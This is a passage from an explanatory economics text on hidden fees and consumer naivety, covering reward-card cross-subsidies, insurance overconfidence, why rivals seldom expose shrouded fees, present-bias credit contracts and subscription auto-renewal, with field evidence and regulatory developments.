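| Above 780 | +$16.00 | $0.4 billion | $680 million |

Over a year, the winners' gains add up to $15.1 billion, which is the study's estimate of how much money reward cards redistribute.

The losses come mostly from borrowing. Agarwal and colleagues studied cardholders whose bank had raised their credit limit without being asked. After the increase, monthly spending rose by $76 more on reward cards than on ordinary cards. Cardholders with high credit scores paid off the extra spending, but those with low scores did not, and their unpaid balances grew by $25 to $34 more on reward cards than on ordinary ones.

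Low-scoring cardholders also made clear mistakes more often. Someone with two cards at the same bank should make the minimum payment on both and put the rest towards the card with the higher interest rate. On reward cards, people with scores below 660 put up to 14% of their repayments on the wrong card, against about 6% for people with scores above 780. This supports using credit scores as a rough measure of sophistication, though a person who loses their job and misses some payments will get a low score without misunderstanding anything.

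The study also counts all interest as a loss, although interest pays for a loan that the cardholder may have wanted. Comparing reward cards with ordinary cards only partly solves this problem. Reward cardholders paid more interest, even though their rates were slightly lower, because they borrowed more, and some may have done so knowingly.

A larger problem with the $15.1 billion is that much of it may have come from shops. When someone spends $100 on a credit card, the shop might receive $97.70. The card issuer keeps $2 of the difference as an interchange fee and might return $1 to the cardholder as a reward. In 2019 the largest American banks collected $41.3 billion in interchange fees and paid out $34.8 billion in rewards, so the fees alone could have covered every reward.

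Banks also earned more on reward cards than on ordinary cards at every credit score level, including an extra $1.30 a month from people with scores above 780. In the running example, by contrast, sellers lose 10 on every sophisticated buyer and recover the loss from naive buyers. The bank figures rely on an assumed interchange rate and leave out operating costs, but they suggest that issuers do not need naive borrowers to fund rewards for careful customers. The $15.1 billion is therefore a better measure of what the winners receive than of what naive cardholders give them.

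Shops may pass the interchange fees on by raising prices for everyone, including people who pay in cash. *Who Pays for Payments?* (Egan, Matvos and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a cross-subsidy from people who pay with cash or debit cards to people who use high-reward credit cards in the same shops. This transfer does not depend on buyers being naive, because a cash customer who understands the system still pays the higher price.

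### From poor to rich?

In a 2009 judgment on overdraft charges, the UK Supreme Court used the phrase "reverse Robin Hood exercise" for a system in which poorer customers pay for the free banking of richer ones. The evidence on income is thinner than the phrase suggests. Armstrong and Vickers say only that it is "plausible" that customers who paid the charges were less well off on average. Heidhues and Kőszegi, describing their article, say that customers who paid repeatedly had significantly lower incomes, a stronger claim than the original.

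Agarwal and colleagues tested the idea directly for credit cards by dividing cardholders into three equal groups by income. The table shows the monthly net reward on reward cards compared with similar ordinary cards.

| Annual income | Credit score below 660 | Credit score above 780 |
|---|---|---|
| Below $44,000 | −$2.60 | +$9.70 |
| $44,000–$79,000 | −$4.90 | +$13.60 |
| Above $79,000 | −$12.70 | +$20.10 |

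The people who lost most had high incomes and low credit scores. Low earners with high scores gained, and the low-income group as a whole gained $1.90 a month relative to similar people with ordinary cards. This evidence suggests that reward cards move money mainly from people who carry expensive debt to people who don't, at every income level.

Net rewards were higher in areas with higher incomes, more education and a smaller share of Black residents. All three patterns disappeared once the study accounted for each area's average credit score. Because credit scores and income are moderately correlated, poor neighbourhoods still lose more on average, even though the transfer depends on credit scores rather than income.

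Whether a hidden fee takes more from the rich or the poor also depends on the product. Armstrong and Vickers point out that people who use a lot of printer toner are probably richer than people who use little, so an expensive cartridge may well take more from the rich. A hidden fee takes money from the poor in particular only if they are more likely to incur it, which has to be checked for each market.

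### Insurance, where careful buyers pay

In all of these cases, naive customers are more profitable than sophisticated ones. When they are less profitable, sophisticated customers subsidise naive ones. *Overconfidence, Insurance, and Paternalism* (Sandroni and Squintani, 2007) studies an insurance market where some high-risk people think they are low-risk. Insurers cannot observe anyone's risk or beliefs. They can offer different policies and see who picks which, but overconfident people and low-risk people pick the same policy because both believe they are low-risk.

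Suppose safe drivers have a 5% chance of an accident and dangerous drivers have a 20% chance. Of the 80 people who consider themselves safe, 60 are right and 20 are overconfident. Their average risk is

(60 × 5% + 20 × 20%) / 80 = 8.75%

so competing insurers charge £87.50 for every £1,000 of cover. Safe drivers would pay £50 if insurers could identify them. In terms of the earlier formula, if each naive buyer costs a seller an extra k to serve instead of bringing in a_max, the price becomes c + t + αk. Here that is 50 + 0.25 × 150 = 87.50.

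Overconfident drivers pay much less than the £200 their cover costs, but they believe their risk is 5%, so they find £87.50 expensive and buy too little insurance. Sandroni and Squintani show that they end up worse off than equally risky drivers who know their risk and insure fully at the higher price. Safe drivers buy less insurance too, and neither group buys any if there are enough overconfident drivers, so the mistake destroys value as well as redistributing money.

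Educating some overconfident drivers now helps the other drivers. If half of the overconfident drivers learn their true risk and switch to the policy for high-risk drivers, the average risk of those who remain falls to 7.1% and the price drops to about £71, which benefits both safe drivers and those who are still overconfident. Compulsory insurance can make everybody better off in a market where everyone knows their own risk, but with enough overconfident drivers it always makes safe drivers worse off, because it forces them to share a policy with even more high-risk people.

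These results are theoretical and depend on strong competition between insurers. Sandroni and Squintani (2013), in *Overconfidence and asymmetric information*, found that when the insurer is a monopoly, an outside observer may be unable to tell a market with overconfident customers from one that just has a different mix of risks.

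## Why rivals rarely expose a hidden fee

A naive buyer in the running example pays 130 for something that costs 100 to supply. An honest rival could apparently charge 105, explain the hidden fee in its advertisements and win that customer at a profit. Shapiro (1995), quoted by Gabaix and Laibson, raised this objection about equipment makers that overcharge for parts and supplies. A maker could raise the price of the machine towards its cost, cut the price of the supplies, and tell buyers that the total was no higher than anyone else's. If overpricing supplies causes any waste, the honest maker can avoid it and keep part of the saving as profit.

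Gabaix and Laibson reply that buyers may believe the advertisement and still not switch.

### What a customer does after the warning

A quarter of buyers are naive, the fee is 40 and the headline price is 90, as before, but avoiding the fee now takes effort or inconvenience worth e = 6. A naive customer who hears the honest rival's warning learns that the fee exists and that they can avoid it. If they stay with the old seller and avoid the fee, they pay 90 and bear 6 in effort, for a total of 96. The honest rival can't charge less than 100, so the customer stays. The warning saves the customer 34 and costs the old seller the fee of 40, but the rival gains nothing.

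Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing". In general, an educated buyer pays c − α·a_max + e at the seller with the hidden fee, and an honest rival needs at least c. Educated buyers stay, and rivals have no reason to educate them, if

α·a_max > e

The left side is the cross-subsidy a buyer loses by switching to an honest seller, and the right side is the trouble the buyer saves. Here the buyer would lose 10 to save 6.

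Shapiro was right that the market is wasteful. Out of every 100 buyers, 75 spend 6 each to avoid a charge for something that, in this version of the model, costs nothing to provide. Switching to an honest seller could save these 75 buyers 450 in total, but they would lose the 750 they now receive from the naive buyers.

If avoiding the fee costs 15, the objection succeeds. Educated buyers now pay 90 + 15 = 105 at the old seller, so a rival can advertise a total price of 104, take every buyer who understands the fee, and earn 4 on each. Competition then leads sellers to charge 85 plus an openly advertised fee of 15. Nobody bothers to avoid a fee of 15, so all buyers pay 100, including the naive ones. (This is the same threshold at which a large education campaign started to help the remaining naive buyers.)

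The condition changes if the extra costs money to supply, as ink does. Sarver's lecture slides on the model, *Shrouded Attributes* (2024), give the general version. Suppose the extra costs the seller 10 and avoiding it still costs the buyer 15. The seller now earns only 30 in profit from the hidden fee on each naive buyer, so the headline price is 100 − 0.25 × 30 = 92.50. An educated buyer who avoids the fee pays 107.50 in total, while an honest rival would have to charge 110 for the product and the extra together. The fee therefore stays hidden, whereas a rival would have exposed it if the extra had cost nothing to supply.

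Naive buyers may also learn to avoid the fee after paying it. Suppose the fee of 40 can fall due every month for a year, and avoiding it costs 6 each time. A seller charging an open fee of 6 would collect 72 a year from each customer. If a quarter of customers are naive and take eight months to learn, the hidden fee brings in an average of 0.25 × 40 × 8 = 80 per customer, so sellers keep it. If they learn after three months, it brings in only 30, and an honest rival can win. Gabaix and Laibson cite evidence that customers pay less in bank fees the longer they have held an account. A particular fee may therefore be profitable only for a limited time, though new customers keep arriving and old ones forget.

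The argument assumes that a customer who knows about the fee can avoid it as easily as anybody else. Someone who goes overdrawn because they forget their direct debits may keep forgetting after the warning. If they realise this, they will compare 130 at the old seller with 105 at the honest one, and switch. The curse of debiasing therefore explains printing costs, which owners can reduce just by printing less, better than it explains fees that people incur by accident.

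### When nobody can avoid the fee

If all buyers have to pay the fee, as with a booking charge, no buyer gets a subsidy that would be a reason to stay with the seller. Without a price floor, an honest rival also can't undercut the sellers who hide the fee. If they charge 60 plus a fee of 40, a rival who explained the fee could only match their total of 100.

A price floor can keep total prices high enough for a rival to undercut. With a floor of 95, two sellers each charge 95 plus a hidden fee of 40 and earn 35 per sale. Neither can lower the headline price, but either could reveal the fees and then charge a lower total. Heidhues and colleagues work out when this is profitable, assuming that one seller can inform every buyer about every fee at no cost.

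Silence earns each seller 35 on half the market, or 17.50 per buyer in the market. A seller who exposes the fees can win the whole market but can't charge more than the product is worth, because buyers now know the total. Exposure therefore fails if

v − c < (floor + a_max − c)/2

If the product is worth 110, a seller who exposes the fees can charge at most 110 and earn 10 per buyer. That is less than the 17.50 from keeping quiet, so both sellers keep quiet and buyers pay 135 for something worth 110. Buyers who learn about the fees also learn that they should not buy at these prices, so the seller has to cut the total by at least 25 to sell to them.

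If the product is worth 150, informed buyers are still willing to pay 135. A seller can reveal the fees, charge 134, and earn 34 from every buyer instead of 35 from half of them. The other seller responds, and competition brings the total down to 100.

More sellers make silence less profitable for each of them, but this helps only if the product is worth more than it costs:

| Value of product | Most a seller can earn by exposing, per buyer | Two sellers | Four sellers | Ten sellers |
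|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | just under 35 | exposure | exposure | exposure |
| 110 | 10 | silence | exposure | exposure |
| 90 | a loss of 10 | silence | silence | silence |

With four sellers, each earns 35/4 = 8.75 per buyer in the market by staying silent, which is less than the 10 it could earn by exposing the fee. A product worth 90 is different because nobody can sell it at a profit to informed buyers. Any share of the hidden profits, however small, is more than a seller could make by telling the truth, so rivals are least likely to expose the fees on the worst products.

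Sophisticated buyers likewise put pressure on sellers to expose fees only for some products. Suppose some buyers see the fee but can't avoid it. They refuse to pay 135 for something worth 110, so silent sellers earn money only from naive buyers, while a seller who exposes the fees can sell to everyone. With two sellers, exposing the fees is then profitable if fewer than 57% of buyers are naive. If the product is worth 90, sophisticated buyers won't buy it whether or not the fees are exposed, so they don't affect the sellers' choice.

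### Why a better alternative may not help

The availability of a good product can make it easier to hide the fee on a bad one. When ten sellers offer the product worth 110, one of them would normally expose the fee. Suppose buyers can also choose an alternative with no hidden fee that is worth 112, costs 100 to make and sells for 100. Sophisticated buyers choose the alternative and gain 12. Naive buyers expect to gain 110 − 95 = 15 from the product with the hidden fee, so they choose that one and lose 25.

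A seller who exposed the fee would now send its naive customers to the honest alternative. To keep them, it would have to charge less than 98, which is below cost. Sellers of the alternative make no profit on it, so they gain nothing from extra customers. All ten sellers therefore keep quiet, and the naive buyers are worse off than if nobody had invented the better product.

Heidhues and colleagues apply this to mutual funds. Investors overlook the annual fees on managed funds. A fund company that explained these fees to its customers would turn them into investors in index funds, which just track the market, are cheap, and earn their providers little. A specialist in index funds such as Vanguard has some reason to educate people if it earns a margin on them, but if education is expensive, it will stop after reaching those who are cheapest to convince.

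Heidhues and colleagues also reason in reverse that if many firms profit from selling a product with a hidden fee and none of them exposes it, the product must be worse than the alternatives. Otherwise, some small firm would have gained by exposing the fee. This inference assumes that exposure is free and reaches everyone, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. If a campaign costs more than a small firm could earn from it, the fee on a good product may stay hidden too.

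Brokers and advisers may also fail to expose a hidden fee. Heidhues and Kőszegi describe a model by Murooka (2015) in which an honest firm and a deceptive one both pay commissions to advisers, who can warn customers about the fee. The advisers do so only if the fee is small. A large fee funds a large commission, so advisers would rather sell the deceptive product to a few customers than win many by being honest. Customers ultimately pay the commissions, so they end up worse off than if the advisers had been unable to warn anybody.

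### When one confusing seller is enough

In all of these models, one honest seller can inform the whole market. Heidhues and Kőszegi also consider the opposite case, where one confusing seller keeps all buyers naive. For example, if one phone company quotes a monthly price that leaves out half the charges, customers may be unable to compare its price with any other company's.

Suppose again that the floor is 95 and the highest fee is 40, but the product is worth 150 and market power t is 20. If all sellers are transparent, they charge a total of 120 and earn 20 per sale. If one seller then obscures its pricing and charges 95 plus a fee of 40, buyers see only headline prices. No rival can set a headline price below 95, so this seller keeps at least half the market. It also earns 35 per sale instead of 20, so the sellers do not all stay transparent. If t is 40, transparent sellers charge 140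 in total and would gain nothing by confusing customers. They can already collect the full fee of 40 on top of a headline price of 100, and cutting the headline price further would not raise their profit.

In this kind of market, stronger competition therefore brings more confusion. If t were 20 and one honest seller could inform everyone, the same market would become transparent. Heidhues and Kőszegi knew of no research on which assumption fits which market. This gap is serious because the two assumptions lead to opposite conclusions about whether adding competitors will help.

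They do give a reason to think confusion has the advantage. Real sellers can usually influence only a few customers at a time. Suppose two sellers with hidden fees have 50 customers each, the product is worth 110, and t is zero. Each seller earns 35 per customer, or 1,750 in total. If one of them educates 5 of the other's customers, it has to cut its total price to 110 to attract them. It then earns 10 on each of its 55 customers, or 550, which is 1,200 less than before.

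Now suppose both sellers are transparent and charge 100, which earns them no profit. A seller who confuses just 5 customers can charge them 95 plus a fee of 40 and make a profit of 175. Educating a few customers is not profitable, because the seller has to offer its low price to everyone. A seller who could quote the 5 educated customers a separate price would have more reason to educate them, but in 2018 Heidhues and Kőszegi said that nobody had studied this case.

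### More sellers, more confusion

Ran Spiegler, who also devised the model of worthless healers, has a second model in which sellers respond to competition by confusing buyers. The working paper version, *Competition over Agents with Boundedly Rational Expectations* (Spiegler 2005), gives the example of banks that offer many services and charge a separate fee for each. A customer doesn't know which services they will need and can't evaluate the whole list, so they check one service at random and choose the bank that charges the least for it.

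Each service creates a gain of 1 for the bank and the customer to divide. Suppose there are three banks, and at two of them the customer's share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the third bank gives customers half the gain on every service, it wins a customer only when both rivals offer less than half on the service the customer checks, which happens a quarter of the time. If it instead gives customers the whole gain on half its services and nothing on the rest, it wins half the time. Both policies give customers half the gain on average, but the second attracts twice as many customers.

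Every bank reasons like this, so adding banks makes the fees more uneven but doesn't lower them on average. With two banks, the customer's share of the gain from a service is spread evenly from 0 to 1. With three, each bank gives away the whole gain on 38% of its services, and with six on about 49%, and it makes up for this on the others. The customer's average share stays at one half. If banks also choose the quality of each service, *Competition over agents with boundedly rational expectations* (Spiegler, 2006) finds that more competition can leave customers worse off, because banks overspend on the quality of some services to win comparisons and customers bear the whole cost.

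The result depends on customers checking different things. If they all checked the interest rate on the main account first, banks would compete fiercely on that rate and recover the money elsewhere, and the split between a headline price and an additional price would return.

*Strategic price complexity in retail financial markets* (Carlin, 2009) models firms that each choose a price and how complicated to make it. The more complicated prices are overall, the more buyers give up comparing and pick a firm at random. Firms with low prices keep them simple so that buyers notice, while firms with high prices complicate them. As the number of firms grows, each is less likely to be the cheapest and so more likely to choose complexity. Carlin cites S&P 500 index funds in the 1990s, when fees rose even though many new funds entered the market.

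Mexico's private pension market shows that having many sellers may do little to keep fees low. Regulation made the funds' investments almost identical, and no small group of firms dominated the industry. Yet according to Hastings and co-authors (2017), cited by Heidhues and Kőszegi, a typical worker who deposited 100 pesos in an account earning 5% a year after inflation would have had 95.4 pesos after five years, compared with about 128 without fees. Workers responded only weakly to price, especially where funds employed a large sales force. This fits models in which complicated fees confuse buyers, but persuasive salespeople could produce the same result even with simple fees.

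In other models, however, competition discourages confusion and hidden fees. In Carlin and Manso (2011), confusing customers costs a fixed amount, and competition reduces confusion because each firm has less to gain from it. In Wenzel (2014), buyers take a warning seriously only after hearing it from several firms. A firm that hides a fee then risks being left with a low headline price and customers who know how to avoid the fee if rivals start issuing warnings. This risk grows with the number of rivals. The effect of adding sellers thus seems to depend on how much it costs firms to confuse customers and how many warnings buyers need, neither of which anyone has measured across markets.

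### Inventing the next fee

If customers gradually learn to avoid existing fees, sellers need new ones. Rivals can easily copy a new contract term, which would normally discourage firms from spending money on inventing it. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka (2016) show in *Exploitative Innovation* that copying doesn't discourage firms when there is a price floor.

Suppose a seller devises a charge that raises the highest possible fee from 40 to 60, and its rival copies it at once. Competition returns the extra 20 to buyers, as before, unless a floor of 95 on the headline price lets the inventor keep it. A product improvement that the rival can copy earns the inventor nothing, because it attracts no additional customers and the headline price stays at the floor.

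Improving the product can even reduce sellers' profits. Suppose two sellers of a product worth 110 keep quiet about their hidden fees and each earn 17.50 per buyer in the market. If an improvement raises the product's value to 120, a seller can earn 20 by exposing the fees, so the sellers no longer keep quiet and both their profits fall to zero. A seller would therefore pay to prevent the improvement.

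A new hidden charge has the opposite effect. If the product is already worth 120, a fee of 40 is too small to keep sellers silent. A fee of 60 earns each silent seller (95 + 60 − 100)/2 = 27.50, more than the 20 from exposure. But this works only if both sellers can charge 60, because a rival limited to 40 would still prefer to speak up. The seller who invents the new charge therefore wants its rival to copy it.

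Heidhues and colleagues think this explains why card issuers have introduced so many confusing terms that others could copy within months. Many issuers send their account data to a firm called Argus, which tells them what fees other issuers charge. Hotels, where the price floor probably doesn't bind, seem much less interested in finding new charges. Printer makers do invent ways to keep out cheap cartridges, but they patent these methods, as the model predicts for a market without a binding floor.

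In the mid-2000s, Chase offered a credit card that let customers move debts from other cards and pay 0% interest on them. The small print allowed the bank to apply repayments to the interest-free debt first. Someone who transferred $2,000 and then spent $500 on the card would pay full interest on the $500 until they had repaid the whole $2,000. Gabaix and Laibson note that a sophisticated customer could get a free loan by transferring a balance and never buying anything with the card.

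### What happens when sellers reveal a price

The theory depends on sellers losing money when they draw attention to a fee. Several field studies have tested this directly.

If eBay bidders take shipping into account, they will bid $2 less when shipping costs $2 more, and the seller's total revenue won't change. Brown, Hossain and Morgan (2010), in *Shrouded Attributes and Information Suppression*, found that raising a hidden shipping charge increased revenue, and that a change in the number of bidders did not explain the increase. Sellers with low shipping charges did better by disclosing them. This is consistent with bidders noticing a charge they can see but not assuming the worst about a hidden one.

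Shoppers make a similar mistake with American sales taxes, which shops usually add at the checkout. Chetty and co-authors (2009), cited by Blake and colleagues, found that making the tax more visible changed people's purchases of personal-care goods in a grocery shop. The shop doesn't keep the tax, so it has no hidden profit to protect. But it still has a reason not to print the full price, because its goods would look more expensive than a nearby rival's.

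In 2012 the ticket site StubHub added its fees at checkout. In 2013 it began showing the full price from the start, while Ticketmaster and other sites continued to add fees late. In August 2015 it ran the experiment described earlier on several million visitors, with a fee of 15% of the ticket price plus any shipping. Visitors who saw full prices spent much less than those who saw the fees only at checkout, even though conspicuous notices told them that everything was included. StubHub then moved the whole site back to late fees.

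Blake and colleagues also tracked clicks and found that users who saw full prices upfront were more likely to leave before looking at any ticket. Those who saw the fee late were more likely to leave at checkout, and they more often went back to look at other tickets, so some of them clearly noticed the fee. Experienced users reacted less, but late fees still led them to spend more. The experiment compares two groups on one site, so it can't show how many buyers StubHub had been losing to its competitors. It does show that two years of advertising all-inclusive prices had not taught buyers to value them.

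In the clearest test of what a warning does, Alan, Cemalcılar and colleagues (*Unshrouding*) worked with Yapı Kredi, one of Turkey's largest banks. The bank charged 60% annual interest on overdrafts and, like other Turkish banks, made them easy to overlook. The main figure on a customer's screen was the amount "available to withdraw", which included the overdraft limit. Advertisements might offer half off the interest without stating the rate.

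Between September and December 2012, the bank texted 108,000 customers who had not used their overdraft in the previous few months. Some messages offered a 50% discount on overdraft interest, some mentioned only that an overdraft was available, and others promoted debit cards or automatic bill payments without mentioning overdrafts.

| Message | Compared with | Change in share of customers who went overdrawn, percentage points (standard error) |
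|---|---|---|
| Any overdraft discount | Overdraft available, no price | −1.2 (0.4) |
| Overdraft discount alone | Overdraft available, no price | −0.7 (0.5) |
| Overdraft discount plus bill-payment discount | Overdraft available, no price | −1.4 (0.5) |
| Overdraft discount plus debit-card discount | Overdraft available, no price | −1.7 (0.5) |
| Overdraft available, no price | No mention of overdrafts | +0.9 (0.4) |

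Offering overdrafts at half price led fewer people to use them. Alan and colleagues conclude that the discount reminded customers that overdrafts cost money, and that this reminder outweighed the saving. The effects are small compared with the 31% of customers who went overdrawn during the experiment, and the discount alone had no statistically clear effect. But a large price cut should have increased use, so even a small fall is hard to explain if customers already had the cost in mind.

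The bank would thus have lost money from both lower interest and fewer borrowers by advertising the price. The experiment doesn't show whether a rival bank could have won these customers with the same information. It does suggest that trying would be expensive, because the effects faded soon after the messages stopped, so the rival would have to keep paying for reminders. In the models, one free announcement informs everybody permanently.

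### Rules that make every seller show the full price

StubHub looked expensive because its competitors were still leaving out their fees. A law can remove this disadvantage by making all sellers start showing the full price at the same time. In the United States, a Federal Trade Commission rule in force since May 2025 requires sellers of live-event tickets and short-term lodging to include mandatory fees in their advertised prices.

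The models' predictions depend on the price floor. Without a floor, sellers who charged 60 plus a fee of 40 would advertise 100, and buyers would pay the same total. With a floor of 95, sellers could no longer keep the fee out of the comparison, and competition would bring the total down from 135 to 100. In both cases, some people would stop buying things that are worth less to them than the full price.

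A rule that requires sellers to include fees in the price works best for fees that every buyer pays. A bank can't include overdraft fees in the price of an account, because they depend on what the customer does later.

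## Contracts that profit from buyers' wrong forecasts of themselves

Some customers would pay overdraft fees they didn't expect even if the bank printed the fee in large type on the first page of the contract. A customer can understand every term and still be wrong about how they will behave later. The seller can then design the contract to profit from that mistake without hiding anything.

### A loan with nothing hidden

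The error that economists have studied most is misjudging one's own future self-control. A person with *present bias* discounts everything later than now by an extra factor, β. At β = 0.7, a payment of 100 later feels like a payment of 70 now. A person's belief about their own future β is written β̂. A sophisticated person has β̂ = β, while a naive person has β̂ above β and so expects more self-control than they will have.

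Suppose a borrower owes a payment of 75 next month but may put it off by paying 100 the month after. Today both dates are in the future, so the borrower would rather pay the 75. The borrower's β is 0.7, but they believe it is β̂ = 0.8. They predict that next month the later payment will feel like 80, so they expect to pay on time. When the month comes, it feels like 70, so they defer and pay 25 more.

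The trap works whenever the payment due is more than β × 100 and less than β̂ × 100:

| Believed β̂ (true β = 0.7) | Payment due | Deferring will feel like, in the borrower's forecast | Deferring actually feels like | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 75 | 80 | 70 | 25 |
| 0.71 | 70.5 | 71 | 70 | 29.5 |
| 0.7 | any | 70 | 70 | no trap |

The borrower who is almost right loses more than the one who is further off. Both would defer a payment just above 70 without having expected to, so the lender needs to know the borrower's true β much more than their belief. Only a borrower who is exactly right avoids this, because they foresee the deferral and treat the loan as costing 100.

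The example simplifies the model in Heidhues and Kőszegi's *Exploiting Naïvete about Self-Control in the Credit Market* (2010). Their general result is that even a nearly sophisticated borrower ends up much worse off than a sophisticated one, because the contract turns a small error in predicting their own preferences into a large error in predicting their own behaviour. Underestimating one's self-control does not make a borrower worse off in the model.

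Some small errors cost borrowers much less. The borrower with β̂ = 0.71 is certain of having slightly more self-control than they do. Another borrower might be 99% sure that their β is 0.7 and see a 1% chance that they have perfect self-control. Facing a payment of 75, they would expect to pay 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 75 = 99.75, only 0.25 less than they actually pay. Heidhues and Kőszegi find large losses only when borrowers think there is a substantial probability that they have more self-control than they do. That condition is easy to meet, since even someone whose beliefs are centred on the truth puts about half the probability above it.

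### Cheap credit and large penalties

Competition can return the lender's extra revenue to borrowers, but they still borrow too much. In a simplified version of the model in their later survey, Heidhues and Kőszegi show that naive borrowers put off repayment at any interest rate up to (1 − β)/β, which is 43% when β = 0.7. Each extra dollar lent therefore brings in interest that naive borrowers do not expect to pay. Lenders keep lending until the value of the last dollar to the borrower, u′(b), satisfies

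u′(b) = 1 − α(1 − β)/β

where b is the size of the loan and α is the naive share. It would be efficient to stop when the last dollar is worth exactly a dollar.

Suppose all borrowers are naive, and the value to them of each extra dollar borrowed falls steadily from $2 for the first dollar to $1 for the thousandth. The efficient loan is $1,000, but lenders offer $1,429. Competition makes them return all the interest, $612, as cash back or air miles. Each borrower still loses $92, because the last $429 of the loan is worth less than $429 to them. This loss is an *exploitation distortion*, real waste created by charging an additional price, rather than a transfer of money.

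Credit cards have the structure the model predicts. A cardholder who repays the whole balance within the grace period typically pays no interest and collects the perks, but one who leaves a single dollar unpaid may owe interest on every purchase. Heidhues and Kőszegi argue that rational borrowers who are unsure when they can repay would instead want an expensive loan with cheap deferral, just as business travellers who are unsure of their plans buy expensive tickets that are cheap to change.

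*Exploiting Naïvete about Self-Control* proposes banning large penalties for deferring small amounts. Suppose a borrower owes 1,000 over two months at no interest, and the discomfort of each payment rises with the square of its size. A borrower with β̂ = 0.71 expects to pay 415 in the first month and actually pays 412. Under the ban, this small error has only a small effect, because the borrower can defer a little without triggering a large penalty. Lenders object that such rules reduce credit. The paper agrees but counts the reduction as a benefit, because borrowers had been borrowing too much. However, its model leaves out default and unexpected loss of income, so it is a poor guide to how the ban would affect people who borrow in an emergency.

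### Gyms, credit cards and phone plans

*Contract Design and Self-Control* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2004) explains how the direction of a buyer's forecasting error determines which part of the price is high. Suppose a gym member expects to go ten times a month but goes four times. If the gym cuts its price per visit by $1 and adds $10 to the monthly fee, the member expects to pay the same total. The gym loses $4 in visit fees and gains $10 in monthly fees. Repeating this change leads towards free visits and a high monthly fee.

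People use tempting products, such as credit, more than they expect, so the seller lowers the upfront fee and charges more for use. A cardholder who expects to owe $100 but ends up owing $500 will accept a 10-point rise in the interest rate in exchange for a $10 cut in the annual fee. The issuer gives up $10 in fees and collects another $50 in interest.

Gym members behave much as the model predicts. In DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006), members who chose a monthly contract costing over $70 went about 4.3 times a month. They paid more than $17 a visit and could have saved an average of $600 by buying passes at $10 a visit instead, as cited by Balzer and Young (2026) in *The Depth and Reach of Exploitation*. Some members may have sensibly paid extra to make each visit free because they expected to skip the gym whenever a visit cost $10. That explanation fits less well with the study's finding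 that members on automatically renewing contracts were slow to cancel after they stopped going.

Grubb's phone customer, who expects to use 400 minutes every month but alternates between 200 and 600, may pick the wrong plan. Suppose one plan charges 10 cents a minute, and another charges $38 for 500 minutes and 40 cents for each extra minute. The customer expects to pay $40 on the first plan and $38 on the second, so they choose the second:

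| Minutes used | Plan at 10 cents a minute | Plan with 500 minutes included |
|---|---|---|
| 400 (the forecast) | $40 | $38 |
| 200 | $20 | $38 |
| 600 | $60 | $78 |
| Actual average | $40 | $58 |

The customer overpays by $18 in both kinds of month, in one for minutes they don't use and in the other for minutes they didn't expect to use. A steep penalty doesn't prove that customers are overconfident. Heidhues and Kőszegi discuss a later model by Grubb in which customers know how often they will run into penalties but not when. The penalties then help the provider offer suitable plans to light and heavy users without discouraging light users from making calls.

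### Menus that sort people by their beliefs

A seller who cannot see what customers believe about themselves can offer several contracts and let them choose. Eliaz and Spiegler (2006) study a monopolist whose customers will all change their minds after signing, though some think they may not.

Suppose a seller can promise at most 100 to customers who stick to their plan, and charges a fee to those who don't. A customer who thinks they have a 50% chance of sticking to it will accept a fee of up to 100. One who thinks they have a 10% chance will accept only about 11, since 0.1 × 100 is about 0.9 × 11. Neither will stick to the plan. If the seller offers the lower fee, the more naive customer will take that contract too, so with equal numbers of each, the seller would collect 11 from everybody instead of 100 from half of them. The seller does better by charging the more naive customers 100 and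 giving the others an honest contract that fixes their behaviour in advance.

Nearly sophisticated customers are therefore safe from exploitation in this model, but they lose heavily in the loan example. That lender could exploit every naive borrower with a single payment just above 70, so it had no reason to leave any of them out. Eliaz and Spiegler's seller would have to offer a much lower fee to attract nearly sophisticated customers, and could not stop the others from taking it too.

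Competition can also sort people by their beliefs. Heidhues and Kőszegi give the example of a shop that sells televisions on credit, with no interest for six months and heavy charges afterwards. A more expensive set comes with a larger discount and a larger interest-free loan, but is harder to pay off in time. Under certain assumptions, the more self-control customers think they have, the more expensive a television they choose. Their choice cannot separate customers who share the same beliefs.

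### Subscriptions that nobody cancels

Sellers profit from automatic renewal when customers wrongly expect to cancel. Regulators call automatic renewal a *negative option*, which *Explaining negative option billing* (Rijo, 2026) defines as any sales term that treats a customer's silence as agreement to pay.

*Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) uses the replacement of expired and lost payment cards to measure how much sellers gain from buyers' wrong forecasts of themselves. When a bank replaces a card, the subscriber usually has to enter the new details or the subscription lapses. The study followed about 635,000 subscriptions to ten large American services. The share of the original subscribers who remained fell by 2 percentage points in an ordinary month and by 8 points a month around a card replacement. Some people might have moved the subscription to another card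 while they waited for the new one, but spending on groceries and petrol on the same account recovered fully, so most seem to have kept using it.

Einav and colleagues fitted two models to this pattern. In the first, subscribers forget about the subscription and reconsider it only occasionally. In the second, they are always aware of it but find cancelling a nuisance.

| | Inattention | Nuisance of cancelling |
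|---|---|---|
| Average increase in seller's revenue | 87% | 120% |
| Range across the ten services | 14–230% | 17–259% |
| Share of the increase removed by requiring an active choice every six months | 45% | 48% |

Under the inattention model, subscribers to one service stayed for an average of 14.2 months and would have stayed for 3.9 months if they had reconsidered every month. At $10 a month, the longer stay costs $142 instead of $39.

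These figures assume that automatic renewal doesn't change how many people sign up. In a field experiment by Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain (2023) at a European newspaper, people were less likely to subscribe if the subscription renewed automatically, so they partly foresaw their own inertia. Sellers therefore lose some customers at the start and gain less from automatic renewal than the table suggests. Prices might also rise if sellers had to ask for consent more often.

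American law on cancelling is unsettled. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted a "click to cancel" rule, but a federal appeals court struck it down on procedural grounds in July 2025. According to *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking with New Questions, New Branding*, by the law firm Kelley Drye, the ruling revived a 1973 rule that covers only plans in which the seller announces each shipment and sends it unless the customer declines. The FTC started again in March 2026 by publishing a notice with no draft rule and asking whether a new rule was needed, as Regulatory Oversight reported in *FTC revives negative option rulemaking* (2026). In recent enforcement, the FTC has relied mainly on an older statute, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act.

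Cities and states have acted on their own. Since 1 October 2026, New York City has required sellers to make cancelling as easy as signing up (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett 2026, *NYC's click-to-cancel rule takes effect Oct. 1*). This helps people who have decided to cancel but does little for those who have forgotten they are paying. Einav and colleagues think forgetting is probably the larger problem, though they call their evidence circumstantial. If they are right, asking subscribers to renew every six months would help subscribers more than making it easier to cancel.

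### Learning from experience

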